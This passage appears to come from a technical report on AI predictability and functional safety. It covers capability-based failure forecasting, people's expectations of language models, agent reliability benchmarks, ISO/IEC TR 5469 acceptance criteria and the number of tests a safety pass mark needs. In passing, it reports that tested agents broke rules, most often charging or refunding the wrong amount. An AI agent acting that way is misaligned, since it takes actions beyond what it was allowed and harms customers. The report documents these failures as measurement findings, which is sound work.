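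The ratings make some forecasts easy to explain. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is two levels below the demand.

For more precise forecasts, the researchers trained an assessor model for each language model. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and it used only the 19 ratings. They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and with a version of Llama, Meta's language model, that they had trained to predict success from the text of the question. The table shows the average AUROC, with more weight given to the more accurate language models:

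| Basis of the forecast | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Llama | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

The researchers withheld whole tasks from the assessor models' training for the second column, and whole benchmarks for the third. The ratings and Llama did equally well on familiar tasks, although the ratings took four seconds to train on a laptop processor and Llama took 300 hours on a GPU. The ratings were clearly better on new benchmarks. The embeddings did worse than guessing on those benchmarks, probably because they relied on patterns that held only in the familiar ones.

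Results varied between language models. On new benchmarks, the AUROC of the ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a more accurate model that reasons step by step before it answers. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute such declines to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. A strong model fails few of the available questions, so an assessor model has few failures to learn from. Calibration worsened less than discrimination, with an average ECE of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

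*Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's press release *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, claims in its blog post *ADeLe* an accuracy of about 88 per cent on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In the 2025 preprint, however, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and an AUROC isn't the proportion of forecasts that were correct. Accuracy can also overstate predictive skill. Predicting success every time would have been correct for about 84 per cent of o1's answers, without identifying a single failure.

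### What people expect

People can often predict when a network will misclassify an image, according to *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025). Poor light, motion blur, and objects that are far away or partly hidden cause trouble for both networks and people. Other mistakes surprise people. Warehouse workers would probably foresee that a robot could misjudge a colleague crouching in a dark aisle, but they would be unlikely to foresee an error caused by one slightly brighter pixel.

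Language models give people fewer visible clues. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise from one answer to another. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, using questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimates, so they trained a model to find pairs that would change them.

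Being able to predict errors matters because people choose what to use a system for. Suppose two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do no other mathematics, while model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user sees that model A is limited and gives it only 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. The same user is impressed by model B and gives it 100 questions in each of the three subjects, of which it answers 200 correctly. Model B is at least as good on every question, but its error rate in use is 33 per cent, while model A's is zero.

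Vafa and colleagues found signs of this effect when they combined their data on people's expectations with the results of real language models. Where mistakes did little harm, larger models matched people's expectations better than smaller ones. Where mistakes were serious, larger models matched them worse, because people became overconfident about the largest models after a short interaction. The study tested GPT-4-generation models, and its survey asked about unnamed, hypothetical models, so it doesn't show what people learn from months of using one system.

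Other experiments suggest why the forecasts go wrong. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) summarises evidence that people assume the same things are difficult for a language model as for a human. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and expected an agent good at one thing to be good at others. They kept expecting this even after seeing evidence against it.

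*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared how hard people thought tasks were with how well three families of language models (GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM) did on them. The models made more mistakes on tasks that people found harder, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. According to a press release from Universitat Politècnica de València, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, this left no "safe zone" in which users could trust the models completely. Newer models had improved mainly on hard tasks. They were also more likely than older models to give a wrong answer instead of avoiding a question they couldn't answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even though they could choose "I'm not sure".

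*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites the same study as evidence that human difficulty ratings predict a model's accuracy well, but notes that people use them poorly when deciding which answers to reject. A buyer could therefore get better forecasts by collecting the ratings and applying a fixed rule than by leaving each user to judge.

The researchers also published dozens of similar failures by models released too late for the study, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples show that the problem persisted but not how common it was, and these models are now old too. The study doesn't seem to have been fully repeated on models from 2025 or 2026, so its error rates shouldn't be applied to current systems.

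### How reliable are AI agents?

The closest recent evidence concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
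|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in their success or failure, the actions taken, the order of those actions, and the resources used |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change, or someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | The calibration, discrimination and Brier score of the agent's own confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

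"Predictability" has a narrower meaning here than in ISO/IEC 22989. The only forecasts were the agents' ratings of their own confidence, which they gave after they had finished.

The main consistency score uses the proportion *p* of successful runs for each task:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect consistency score. The number of runs also affects the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 over five runs, because all or nearly all of the runs would sometimes agree by chance.

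The score for how often an agent takes each action can differ from the score for the order of its actions. Suppose an agent searches, opens a file, calculates and answers in one run. In a second run, it opens the file before it searches, then calculates and answers. The frequencies are identical, so the frequency score is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two changes out of four steps, so the order score is 0.5.

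Each robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. The overall reliability score averages the first three dimensions and leaves out safety, because a good average could hide rare but catastrophic harm.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so only the other 26 counted. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model supported it.

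Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the 24 months. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low for all the models, including the newest, so an agent that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. The agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models can solve a problem in more ways.

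Progress on the other dimensions was uneven. Most agents coped well with tool faults and changed data formats, but many did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. The latest models were only modestly better at this, so the sensitivity to wording described in the 2024 *Nature* study remains. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The newest models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

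The results cover only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and a language model judged the safety violations. The choice of metrics matters too. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy, but the score for the predictability dimension is 1 minus the Brier score, which partly depends on accuracy. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time and always reports 0.95 gets 0.95. One that is right half the time and honestly reports 0.5 gets 0.75, although both are perfectly calibrated and neither can identify its errors. Some of the rise in this score could therefore come from higher accuracy. (The paper also misstates the SIL 4 limit for low-demand functions as 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴.)

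Another 2026 paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, unrelated to the one on satellite images, supports the finding on consistency. It tested twelve language models three times each on a medical education task. Several were flawless in one run and failed completely in another. A benchmark that used only the flawless run would have ranked them among the best.

### Would forecasts work in a safety standard?

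A forecast test would show whether people's assumptions are reliable, which the definition in ISO/IEC 22989 gives no way to find out. The result depends on who makes the forecasts, so a standard would have to specify the forecasters, what they had seen of the system beforehand, and whether to use their average score or the weakest group's. For a protective stop, the weakest group's score seems the right choice, because the machine can also hit someone unfamiliar with it, such as a delivery driver on a first visit.

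Workers who have watched the robot for a month may predict its actions better than they did on the first day, although the experiments on mental models suggest that some misconceptions survive. If they come to expect that the robot always stops, they may also walk closer to it, and it will then encounter scenes that were rare during the test. A software update can make their experience misleading without anyone noticing. The engineer would have to repeat the test after such changes, using new participants if she wants to know what a newcomer would expect.

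Unlike a person, an assessor model doesn't get used to the robot, and an engineer can run it on thousands of scenes with little effort. However, it can fail under distribution shift, just as the original system can. In the general-scales study, embeddings that worked well on familiar tasks were worse than useless on new benchmarks. If the robot moves to a cold store where frost forms on the camera, the images will be unfamiliar to both the depth network and an assessor trained in the old warehouse, and the forecasts may stay optimistic while errors increase. The engineer can check for this by withholding a whole warehouse or season from the assessor's training data and testing the assessor on it, as the researchers did with whole benchmarks.

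Rare failures are a harder problem because an assessor model learns from examples of failure, and a network good enough for a safety function should produce very few. The engineer can stage difficult scenes to get more, but these differ from normal operation. Existing results are also far from what the safety integrity levels require. The assessor model for GPT-3 avoided 46 per cent of failures, which is useful for saving money on data processing. If one did equally well on the robot's dangerous failures, more than half would remain, while each step up in safety integrity level requires a tenfold reduction.

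The most practical use may be to test the forecasts that manufacturers already make. A statement in the robot's manual that the protective stop works in dry aisles above a certain light level is a forecast about every scene that fits that description. An independent safety assessor could choose new scenes that fit, run the robot in them, and count the failures. The assessor could also ask workers who have read the manual which scenes they think it covers. If the workers include a polished floor that reflects the ceiling lights and the manufacturer does not, the manual needs rewriting, even if the robot passes every test in the conditions the manufacturer intended.

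## How does a general property become a test with a pass mark?

An assessor who counts failures in the scenes that the robot's manual covers also needs a limit on how many are acceptable, which the definitions of predictability don't supply. Clause 7 of TR 5469 describes how engineers can turn a general property into an acceptance criterion, which is a stated condition that evidence must meet before anyone accepts a component. The condition is often a metric with a threshold.

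### The method in TR 5469

The Bureau of Indian Standards reprint divides the creation and use of an AI system into three stages: data acquisition, "knowledge induction" (which includes training), and the processing of inputs to generate outputs. For each stage, engineers take four steps:

1. They choose desirable properties, either from existing standards or to suit the application.
2. They break each property down into topics, which are mostly questions about the system.
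3. They choose detailed methods and techniques for each topic.
4. They set acceptance criteria for those methods, possibly with metrics or thresholds.

Egawa and Mariani illustrate the steps with verifiability. One topic is how to assess the network's performance. Engineers define what counts as a correct output and which range of inputs to evaluate, which gives them key performance indicators (KPIs) for single pixels, images, sequences of images and the whole data set. The slide labels this last step "Acceptance Criteria / KPI", but an indicator such as the average distance error becomes a criterion only when someone adds a limit, for example 10 centimetres.

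According to a note in TR 5469, engineers identify and confirm the criteria during development. The note doesn't require them to set the thresholds before they see test results, but they would be wise to do so, because a team that sets its pass mark afterwards can choose one that the network already meets.

The criteria then become part of an overall acceptance argument, which has to show that they are consistent with a general criterion for acceptable risk. This can be an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For the warehouse robot, the main claim might be that the protective stop keeps the risk of collision tolerable in the aisles the manual describes. A supporting claim might be that the depth network's errors are too small to delay the stop dangerously, with test results as evidence. The case also has to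 include reasons why those results support the claim, such as how the test scenes resemble the aisles.

### ALARP and other risk criteria

TR 5469 names four general risk criteria without explaining them. One is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", which comes from British safety law. Under ALARP, some risks are too high to accept whatever the benefit. Below that limit, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost and effort of the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent.

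Meeting a pass mark can show that a risk is below the limit, but not that it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Suppose the depth network meets every threshold, but a cheap lens heater would prevent most of its remaining errors in damp weather. The manufacturer would still have to fit the heater or show that its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

The other criteria compare the new system with something that already exists. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, which for the robot might be a laser scanner. MEM, "minimum endogenous mortality", limits how much a new system can add to the death rate of the age group with the lowest rate. PRB presumably stands for "positive risk balance", a criterion from the debate on self-driving cars that requires the system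 to cause less harm overall than the human drivers it replaces.

The choice of criterion can decide whether a network passes. For example, a depth network might be much safer than a tired forklift driver but less safe than a laser scanner, so it would pass if the criterion were to match the driver and fail if it were to match the scanner.

### Technology classes and usage levels

The three technology classes depend on whether engineers can name adequate methods. The same assumption underlies the draft third edition of IEC 61508. The classes apply to each part of an AI component separately, so the C++ libraries that the robot's network runs on can be class I even though the trained model is not. A model can also be class I if it is simple enough for engineers to set its parameters by hand, as with some linear functions.

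TR 5469 combines the classes with six usage levels, which depend on what the AI technology does. It puts the robot's depth network at level A1. The other examples here are illustrations:

| Level | Role of the AI technology | Example in a warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, with automated decisions possible | The depth network behind the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A network that tells maintenance staff about a dirty lens |
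| B1 | Development tool only; the resulting function can make automated decisions | A tool that writes code for the braking logic |
| B2 | Development tool only; no automated decisions possible | A tool that suggests extra test scenes |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner that changes how often robots meet people |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A barcode reader on a separate computer |

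Engineers can apply existing functional safety standards to class I technology at every level, and to any class at level D. For class II at levels A1 to C, they have to assemble an "appropriate set of requirements" from existing risk-reduction concepts and the literature that TR 5469 reviews. The classification table has the same phrase at every level from A1 to C, so a manufacturer can't tell from it how much stricter the requirements should be for the depth network than for the route planner.

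According to the table, no appropriate set of properties and methods was known for class III at levels A1 to C when the document was published. Clause 10.2.5 seems to conflict with this. It describes treating an AI system as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour and calculating a confidence interval for its maximum error, and it allows engineers to consider such statistics in the justification for both class II and class III.

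If the statistics were enough to show adequate risk reduction, the component would be class II by definition, because engineers would have found a suitable method. Otherwise, the statistics can't justify using a class III component in a safety function. The most charitable reading is that statistics can form part of a case for moving a component from class III to class II. That fits the table's wording about the time of publication, since the class depends on what engineers know how to do, so the same network could change class when someone develops a better method. But the clause doesn't explain this, and a manufacturer could easily take it as permission to rely on test statistics alone. Doing so would achieve little under the draft third edition, which has no SIL route for class III software.

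### The car and the robot in Annex B

Annex B applies the method to two systems. One is a car whose cameras feed a deep neural network that perceives the surroundings, including pedestrians. The other is the warehouse robot. The annex chooses properties for each and marks the stages at which they matter:

| Property | Car | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Learning, output | Data, learning, output |
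| Domain shift | Learning, output | Learning, output |
| Robustness | Data, output | Data, output |
| Interpretability | Output | Learning, output |
| Generalisation | Output | Not listed |
| Diversity | Data, learning, output | Not listed |
| Confidence | Output | Not listed |
| Verifiability | Not listed | Learning, output |
| Explainability | Not listed | Learning |

Predictability is not on either list. Parts of it appear under other names, since each property comes with questions. Under domain shift, the robot's developers have to consider what happens if the warehouse differs from the training environment. Under generalisation, the car's developers consider whether the network can interpolate between the inputs it has learned from. None of the questions is about what workers or pedestrians expect. (The annex is also a little careless about the robot. Its text lists transparency, but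 the table has explainability instead, although ISO/IEC 22989 defines them differently.)

The annex works through only one property at one stage for each system. For the car, the property is specifiability and the stage is learning, where the topics are the data set and the labelling policy. In the example, developers collect daytime images of different road types in different weather. Two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each image, pixel by pixel, and a third re-marks a random 10 per cent of the images. The indicators are the coverage and distribution of the data set and the distribution of labelling quality. The annex sets no minimum coverage, and the 10 per cent is the share of images to check, not a required rate of agreement between annotators.

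For the robot, the annex takes verifiability at the output stage and breaks it down into four questions:

- How do engineers assess the network's performance?
- How does that performance relate to existing standards for safety sensors?
- How can they tell that the verification process is accurate, for example when a failure needs a combination of factors?
- How do they know when verification is complete?

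Many of the entries in the annex's "Compliance criteria" column are documents or activities, such as test plans, traceability documents, independently reviewed results and tool qualification. A network can be dangerous even if its test plan is excellent. "Predetermined stopping criteria" comes closest to a pass mark, but the annex doesn't give a value or a way to calculate one.

Leaving out the numbers is reasonable, because a distance error that is harmless on a slow robot could be fatal on a fast truck. Even so, the annex concludes rather quickly that the same analysis applies to the other properties and that the robot's AI is therefore class II. This shows at most that methods exist for examining the network, not what result the network would need to pass.

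### ISO/IEC TS 22440

TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, could fill this gap. ISO and IEC first planned it as a single document. The Serbian standards institute's project record lists that project as ending on 6 May 2024, and the standards catalogue Genorma shows a new first part entering the work programme the same day. The series now has three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application.

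All three parts cover AI inside a safety-related function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI tools used to design, develop and verify safety functions. According to DIN's project page for part 1, manufacturers should use the requirements together with the applicable functional safety standards.

Part 2 applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, with details on machine learning and some general material on how security threats affect safety. Its purpose statement, in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, includes "the unpredictability of AI behavior in complex scenarios" among the issues the series covers. A joint working group of AI specialists and functional safety specialists is writing Part 2.

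A worked example with numbers would fit best in part 3. The committee ballot on that part closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian institute's entry for it. A committee draft can still change after national members comment. *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), a set of workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety applications, still described TS 22440 as a draft in June 2026. The slides also mention an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, which would matter for usage levels B1 and B2.

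The public descriptions of the three parts don't list any properties, metrics or thresholds, so it is unclear whether predictability will have its own criteria. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 relies on TS 22440 for class II software. If that edition comes out before TS 22440, it will refer manufacturers to requirements that aren't final.

### A derivation for the protective stop

Engineers can already apply the four steps to predictability. The derivation below is an illustration and is not part of TR 5469. Its speeds, rates and thresholds are assumptions that a real manufacturer would have to replace with measurements.

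The engineer starts with what people need to be able to assume. For example, they may need to assume that in dry aisles above a stated light level, a robot will come to a complete stop before it reaches a person walking towards it.

Suppose the robot travels at 1 metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it takes 1 second to stop. Another 0.25 seconds can pass between the moment the person crosses the stopping line and the moment the brakes act, including the wait for the next camera frame. The person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The distance needed is the robot's travel before braking, plus its travel while braking, plus the distance the person covers in the whole 1.25 seconds:

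distance needed = 1 × 0.25 + 1² / (2 × 1) + 1.6 × 1.25 = 0.25 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 2.75 metres

The robot brakes when the estimated distance falls to 3.3 metres, which leaves 55 centimetres to spare. The engineer divides this margin as follows:

- 10 centimetres for the average error in the worst type of scene
- 5 centimetres for variation between repeated readings
- 26 centimetres for two bad frames in a row
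- 14 centimetres in reserve for worn brakes and dusty floors

A frame is bad if the network overestimates the distance by more than 15 centimetres. Underestimates only make the robot stop early. Frames arrive every 0.05 seconds and the gap closes at 2.6 metres per second, so the gap shrinks by up to 13 centimetres with each bad frame. A third bad frame in a row would use up nearly all of the reserve, so the engineer counts three or more in a row as a late stop.

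She also needs a limit on how often late stops happen. At SIL 2, the whole safety function must have fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. She gives half of that to the network and leaves the rest for the camera, the computer and the brakes. If people walk into the robot's path five times per hour of operation, the limit per encounter is:

(10⁻⁶ / 2) / 5 = 10⁻⁷

That is one late stop in ten million encounters. TR 5469 suggests deriving acceptable failure rates this way, from the goals for the whole system, when engineers can't prove that a function is correct.

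The full set of provisional pass marks covers all three stages:

| Stage | Topic | Method | Provisional pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Do the test scenes cover the known hazards? | List the conditions in each scene and check their combinations | Every combination of values for any three conditions appears |
| Learning | Would the same training give similar behaviour again? | Train five networks from different random starting points | All five meet the output marks |
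| Output | Are errors within the braking margin? | Place a mannequin at measured distances | Average overestimate of at most 10 cm in the worst scene type |
| Output | Do repeated readings agree? | Take several readings of each scene | Repeatability limit of at most 5 cm |
| Output | How often does the robot stop late? | Test on staged and recorded encounters | Fewer than 1 in 10 million encounters, for each scene type |
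| Output | Do people know where the stop may not work? | Give workers the manual and ask about new scenes | At most 5 per cent expect a stop in any excluded scene type |

The mark for the data comes from the way hazards combine. Suppose the hazard analysis identifies five conditions (light, floor, posture, clothing and obstruction) with three values each. There are 243 complete combinations. About a dozen well-chosen scenes can include every pair of values, but they might leave out a worker who is crouching, in dark clothes, on a wet floor. To include all 270 triples, the engineer needs at least 27 scenes. An annex of TR 5469 suggests pairs for requirements at a middle level and stricter coverage, such as triples, where the risk is more severe. She chooses triples because a collision could cripple someone. (Wet floors belong in the test even though the manual excludes them, since somebody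 will eventually spill something in a dry aisle.)

The developers train five networks because workers will assume that the robot still behaves the same way after a software update, and won't relearn its behavior each time. If only three of the five networks pass, the developers can't expect the next retrained version to behave as the manual describes, and the three passes may be partly due to luck.

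The two distance marks come directly from the braking margin. In the repeatability example, the network placed the crouching mannequin 16 centimetres too far away on average, so it would fail the 10-centimetre mark however consistent its readings were. A network can pass both marks and still make occasional large errors, because one mark limits an average and the other covers only 95 per cent of differences between readings. The mark for late stops is meant to limit these errors.

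The engineer applies the pass mark for late stops to each scene type because an average could hide an unfair risk. If crouching workers account for 1 per cent of encounters, an overall limit of one in ten million would allow the robot to stop late in one in 100,000 encounters with them. The person who restocks the bottom shelves would bear nearly all of that risk.

Of the six pass marks, the 5 per cent for workers' expectations has the weakest basis. Someone who expects the robot to stop on a wet floor may step in front of it, but the engineer has no data on how often people act on such expectations, so she cannot estimate how many collisions they would cause. She could start at 5 per cent and tighten the mark if incident reports show that people misjudge the robot.

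Testing whether the robot stops late requires more than one method. For the final on-site test of a stopping function, TR 5469 recommends repeating the test and checking statistically that the relevant values stay within a predefined limit. For testing how well a system detects people, it recommends a large database whose size depends on the target failure rate. The robot needs both tests because recorded images can't reveal worn brakes, and staging ten million encounters with a mannequin is impractical.

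The marks also depend on the rest of the machine, so whoever approves a speed change has to derive them again. If the warehouse raises the robot's speed to 1.5 metres per second, the distance needed becomes 4.3 metres, and a robot that brakes at 3.3 metres will stop too late even with a perfect network. In a similar example in TR 5469, a higher machine speed changes the acceptable distance to an operator while the sensor data stay the same.

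### AMLAS and assurance through process

Most of the pass marks in the derivation concern the size of errors and whether they stay small in different scenes. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), guidance from the University of York, starts from the same two ideas, which are performance and robustness. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS shows developers how to build safety assurance into components that learn offline from labelled examples, and always bases the components' safety requirements on these two properties.

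In the robot's case, the limit of 10 centimetres is a performance requirement, and the demand that it hold in every scene type is a robustness requirement. The test of workers' expectations is neither. TR 5469 could accommodate it because engineers choose the properties case by case, but this also lets a manufacturer leave out a property that its product would fail. Under AMLAS, manufacturers have to address the same properties, which makes their safety cases easier to compare.

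A longer list of properties would not necessarily help, because an engineer would still have to find a metric and a limit for each one. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* also describes a white paper on certification from the DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning) project, which lists properties including auditability, data quality, explainability, maintainability, resilience, robustness, specifiability and verifiability. Predictability is not among these examples either.

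*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) offers metrics for AI agents that it connects to TR 5469. They include the rate of unsafe actions, whether the agent waits for confirmation before acting, and whether people can interrupt it. The framework presents these as evidence for a functional safety analysis, not as a safety standard. An agent that controls a crane and one that books meeting rooms could have the same rate of unsafe actions, but the acceptable rate for each would have to come from the hazard analysis.

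An older approach relies less on measured outputs and more on how developers work. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) follows the principle in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, that more hazardous functions require more rigorous development. It adapts the standard's process requirements to machine learning and adds new ones, but acknowledges that many of them were still being actively researched.

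*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) helps separate the two approaches. It classifies an assessment of the development process as evidence of a reliable process, and a quantitative evaluation of the dangerous failure rate as evidence of reliable output. A record of successful use counts as both. For the quantitative evaluation, it refers to IEC TS 62998-1, one of the sensor standards that Annex B names for the robot. The late-stop mark is evidence of reliable output. Process evidence can't replace it, because a careful team can still train a network that misjudges crouching workers. But process evidence does give an assessor a reason to trust the test results.

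### Can the robot pass and still be unpredictable?

A component can meet a metric without having the property the metric is supposed to represent. Suppose the robot's network has learned to judge distance mainly from how high a person's feet appear in the image. This works well on a level floor, where the feet of people further away appear higher up, so the network could pass every distance test in a warehouse with level floors. On a loading ramp that slopes upwards, a person's feet appear higher than they would at the same distance on a level floor, so the network would place them too far away. Workers who had watched the robot stop correctly for months would have no reason to expect this error.

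TR 5469 warns in general terms that metrics reduce information and can obscure safety issues, and that good accuracy is usually not enough to ensure the required safety properties. It recommends using several metrics, which would help if they had different weaknesses. But if every test took place on a level floor, the average error, the repeatability limit and the late-stop rate would all leave out the ramp.

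*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) traces the difficulty to the missing specification. A training set that stands in for one is necessarily incomplete, so engineers can't be sure that the network always deals with the hazards. Training doesn't count as verification either, because the trained model is correct with respect to the training set "by construction", within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm. Test scenes have a similar weakness if developers keep retraining until the network passes them, because the scenes eventually become, in effect, part of the training data. A separate test team with its own undisclosed scenes makes this less likely, and TR 5469 lists such independence among its measures, but the team would still have to think of including the ramp in its scenes.

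One reply is to combine evidence of different types. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) accepts that nobody can specify the correct output for every input in any but the most trivial applications. Engineers should therefore express safety as constraints on the model's behaviour that allow limited deviations on individual inputs. The paper examines how several types of evidence can together support the claim that a system meets a quantitative criterion, as ISO 21448 requires. (ISO 21448 is a road vehicle standard on hazards that arise when a system works as built but its performance or specification is inadequate.)

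Engineers could also analyze which parts of the image influence the robot's distance estimate. If the analysis showed that the estimate relied on the floor around the feet, they would have a reason to test slopes. A survey of the customer's site might also reveal the ramp. Neither method would be sufficient alone, since TR 5469 cautions that such explanations can leave other processes in the network unexplained, and a survey covers only one site. But neither depends on the test scenes, so they have a reasonable chance of exposing what the scenes missed.

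Another response would be to drop the metrics and have assessors judge the general property directly. The US Federal Aviation Administration tried something similar with its Overarching Properties, an alternative to the usual rules for aircraft software. They require that the defined behaviour is what people want (intent), that the implementation follows it under foreseeable conditions (correctness), and that anything the implementation adds beyond it has no unacceptable effect on safety (acceptability). *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) objects that these properties are harder to enforce because there is no clear checklist of criteria. Two assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same robot, and the manufacturer couldn't know beforehand what either would accept.

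The objection is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof, but pass marks are still useful. A failure is informative even if the set of marks is incomplete. An average error of 16 centimetres for crouching workers exceeds the 10 centimetres allowed for it in the braking margin, so the robot should not go into service until someone has fixed the error, however well the network performs otherwise. A pass is only as strong as the assurance case's reasons for thinking that the scenes, people and floors in the test resemble those the robot will meet.

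## How many tests does a pass mark need?

The strictest of the robot's pass marks allows fewer than one late stop in ten million encounters. Suppose the engineer tests 10,000 encounters and sees no late stops. A robot that stops late once in 10,000 encounters on average would have a 37 per cent chance of doing the same. To claim a pass, she has to run enough tests that a robot worse than the mark would probably stop late at least once.

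### The zero-failure formula

Let *p* be the highest failure probability the pass mark allows. If the tests are independent and each fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that chance must be at most 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of tests:

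*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a limit of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the engineer needs 299 tests without a failure. For 0.1 per cent she needs 2,995. When *p* is small, the number of tests needed is very close to 3/*p*.

The same rule works for a failure rate per hour. To show that the rate is below one failure in ten million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, a machine has to run for about 30 million hours (about 3,400 years) without a dangerous failure.

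The robot's mark counts encounters, so it needs 30 million of them. At five per hour, one robot would take 684 years and a fleet of 1,000 would take about eight months. But the mark applies to each scene type separately. If crouching workers account for 1 per cent of encounters, the fleet would need 68 years to meet enough of them. (A proven laser scanner would have to do the actual stopping in the meantime, while the network's decisions were only recorded.)

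The 95 per cent is confidence in the classical sense, which describes the test, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A robot worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. This doesn't mean that a robot that passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough.

Good systems also often fail the test. A network that fails in 0.5 per cent of cases, half the 1 per cent limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 299 tests. Even a network with a failure rate a tenth of the limit would fail at least one of them about a quarter of the time.

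### What one failure does to the numbers

If the plan allows one failure, the engineer needs enough tests that a robot at the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of failing once or not at all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Limit on failures | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | about 47 million |

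One failure increases the testing required by about 58 per cent. For the limit of one failure in ten million hours, the total rises from 3,400 to 5,400 years.

The engineer has to choose the test plan before she starts. Suppose she intends to run 299 tests, sees one failure, and continues to 473 tests in total without another. She has given the network two chances to pass, and a network with a true failure probability of 1 per cent would pass on one of them 7.6 per cent of the time.

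These numbers also assume nobody changes the network after the failure. If the developers retrain it to fix the problem, the earlier passes belong to a different network, so the count goes back to zero.

### The classic arguments against testing alone

In 1993, two papers argued that testing can't establish the extremely low failure rates that aircraft controls and similar systems require. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considered a computer with at most one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, so testers would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years to see one failure on one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

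Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what failure-free running tells an observer who knows nothing else about the software. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

An observer who has seen 1,000 hours without a failure can give even odds that the next 1,000 will also be free of failures. The observer would need to have seen a billion hours without a failure to give even odds on another billion.

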